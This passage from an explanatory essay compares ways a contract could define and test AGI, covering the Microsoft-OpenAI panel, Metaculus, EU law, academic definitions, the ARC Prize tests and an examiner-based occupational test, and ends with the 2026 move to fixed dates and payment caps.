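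Each arrangement tried so far has some of these parts. Microsoft and OpenAI announced an independent panel in 2025 but no test for it to apply. Metaculus has detailed tests and staff who judge whether they have been met, but it can't freely revise the conditions because forecasters have already made predictions under the old ones. The European law has a threshold, a public authority to apply it and a procedure for changing it, but these cover computing power and risk, not AGI.

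Most of the researchers' definitions would need a lot of work before a contract could use them. Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score, and Levels of AGI has no benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues leave the choice of tests to the graders, which is risky when a licence worth billions depends on the score. Burnell and colleagues' independent checks and human comparisons are close to what a court would want, but their method produces a profile with no pass mark.

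The ARC Prize Foundation has the most complete testing system. It keeps its official tests private, runs them itself, publishes its scoring rule and replaces a test once machines have mastered it. A contract could reasonably tie a payment to an ARC-AGI score, but the payment would be for good performance at unfamiliar games rather than for AGI, because the foundation denies that a perfect score on its latest test would prove AGI.

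A contract could probably use the economic definition, but testing it would be expensive. Two companies could agree on 200 occupations from a particular year's edition of an employment database. Each would choose one examiner, and those two would choose a third. The examiners would set real assignments from each occupation and allow the machine as much supervision as a competent new employee gets. The contract would set the share of occupations the machine had to pass and let the examiners replace any assignment that leaked, but not change the pass mark. Even Epoch AI's much smaller test required staff to grade the work by hand.

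This would settle whether the machine had met the contract's definition, but people who use another definition could still deny that it was an AGI. It would also leave Microsoft and OpenAI unsure for years about when their rights would end. In April 2026 they instead chose fixed dates and a cap on payments, which can be checked against a calendar and accounts.
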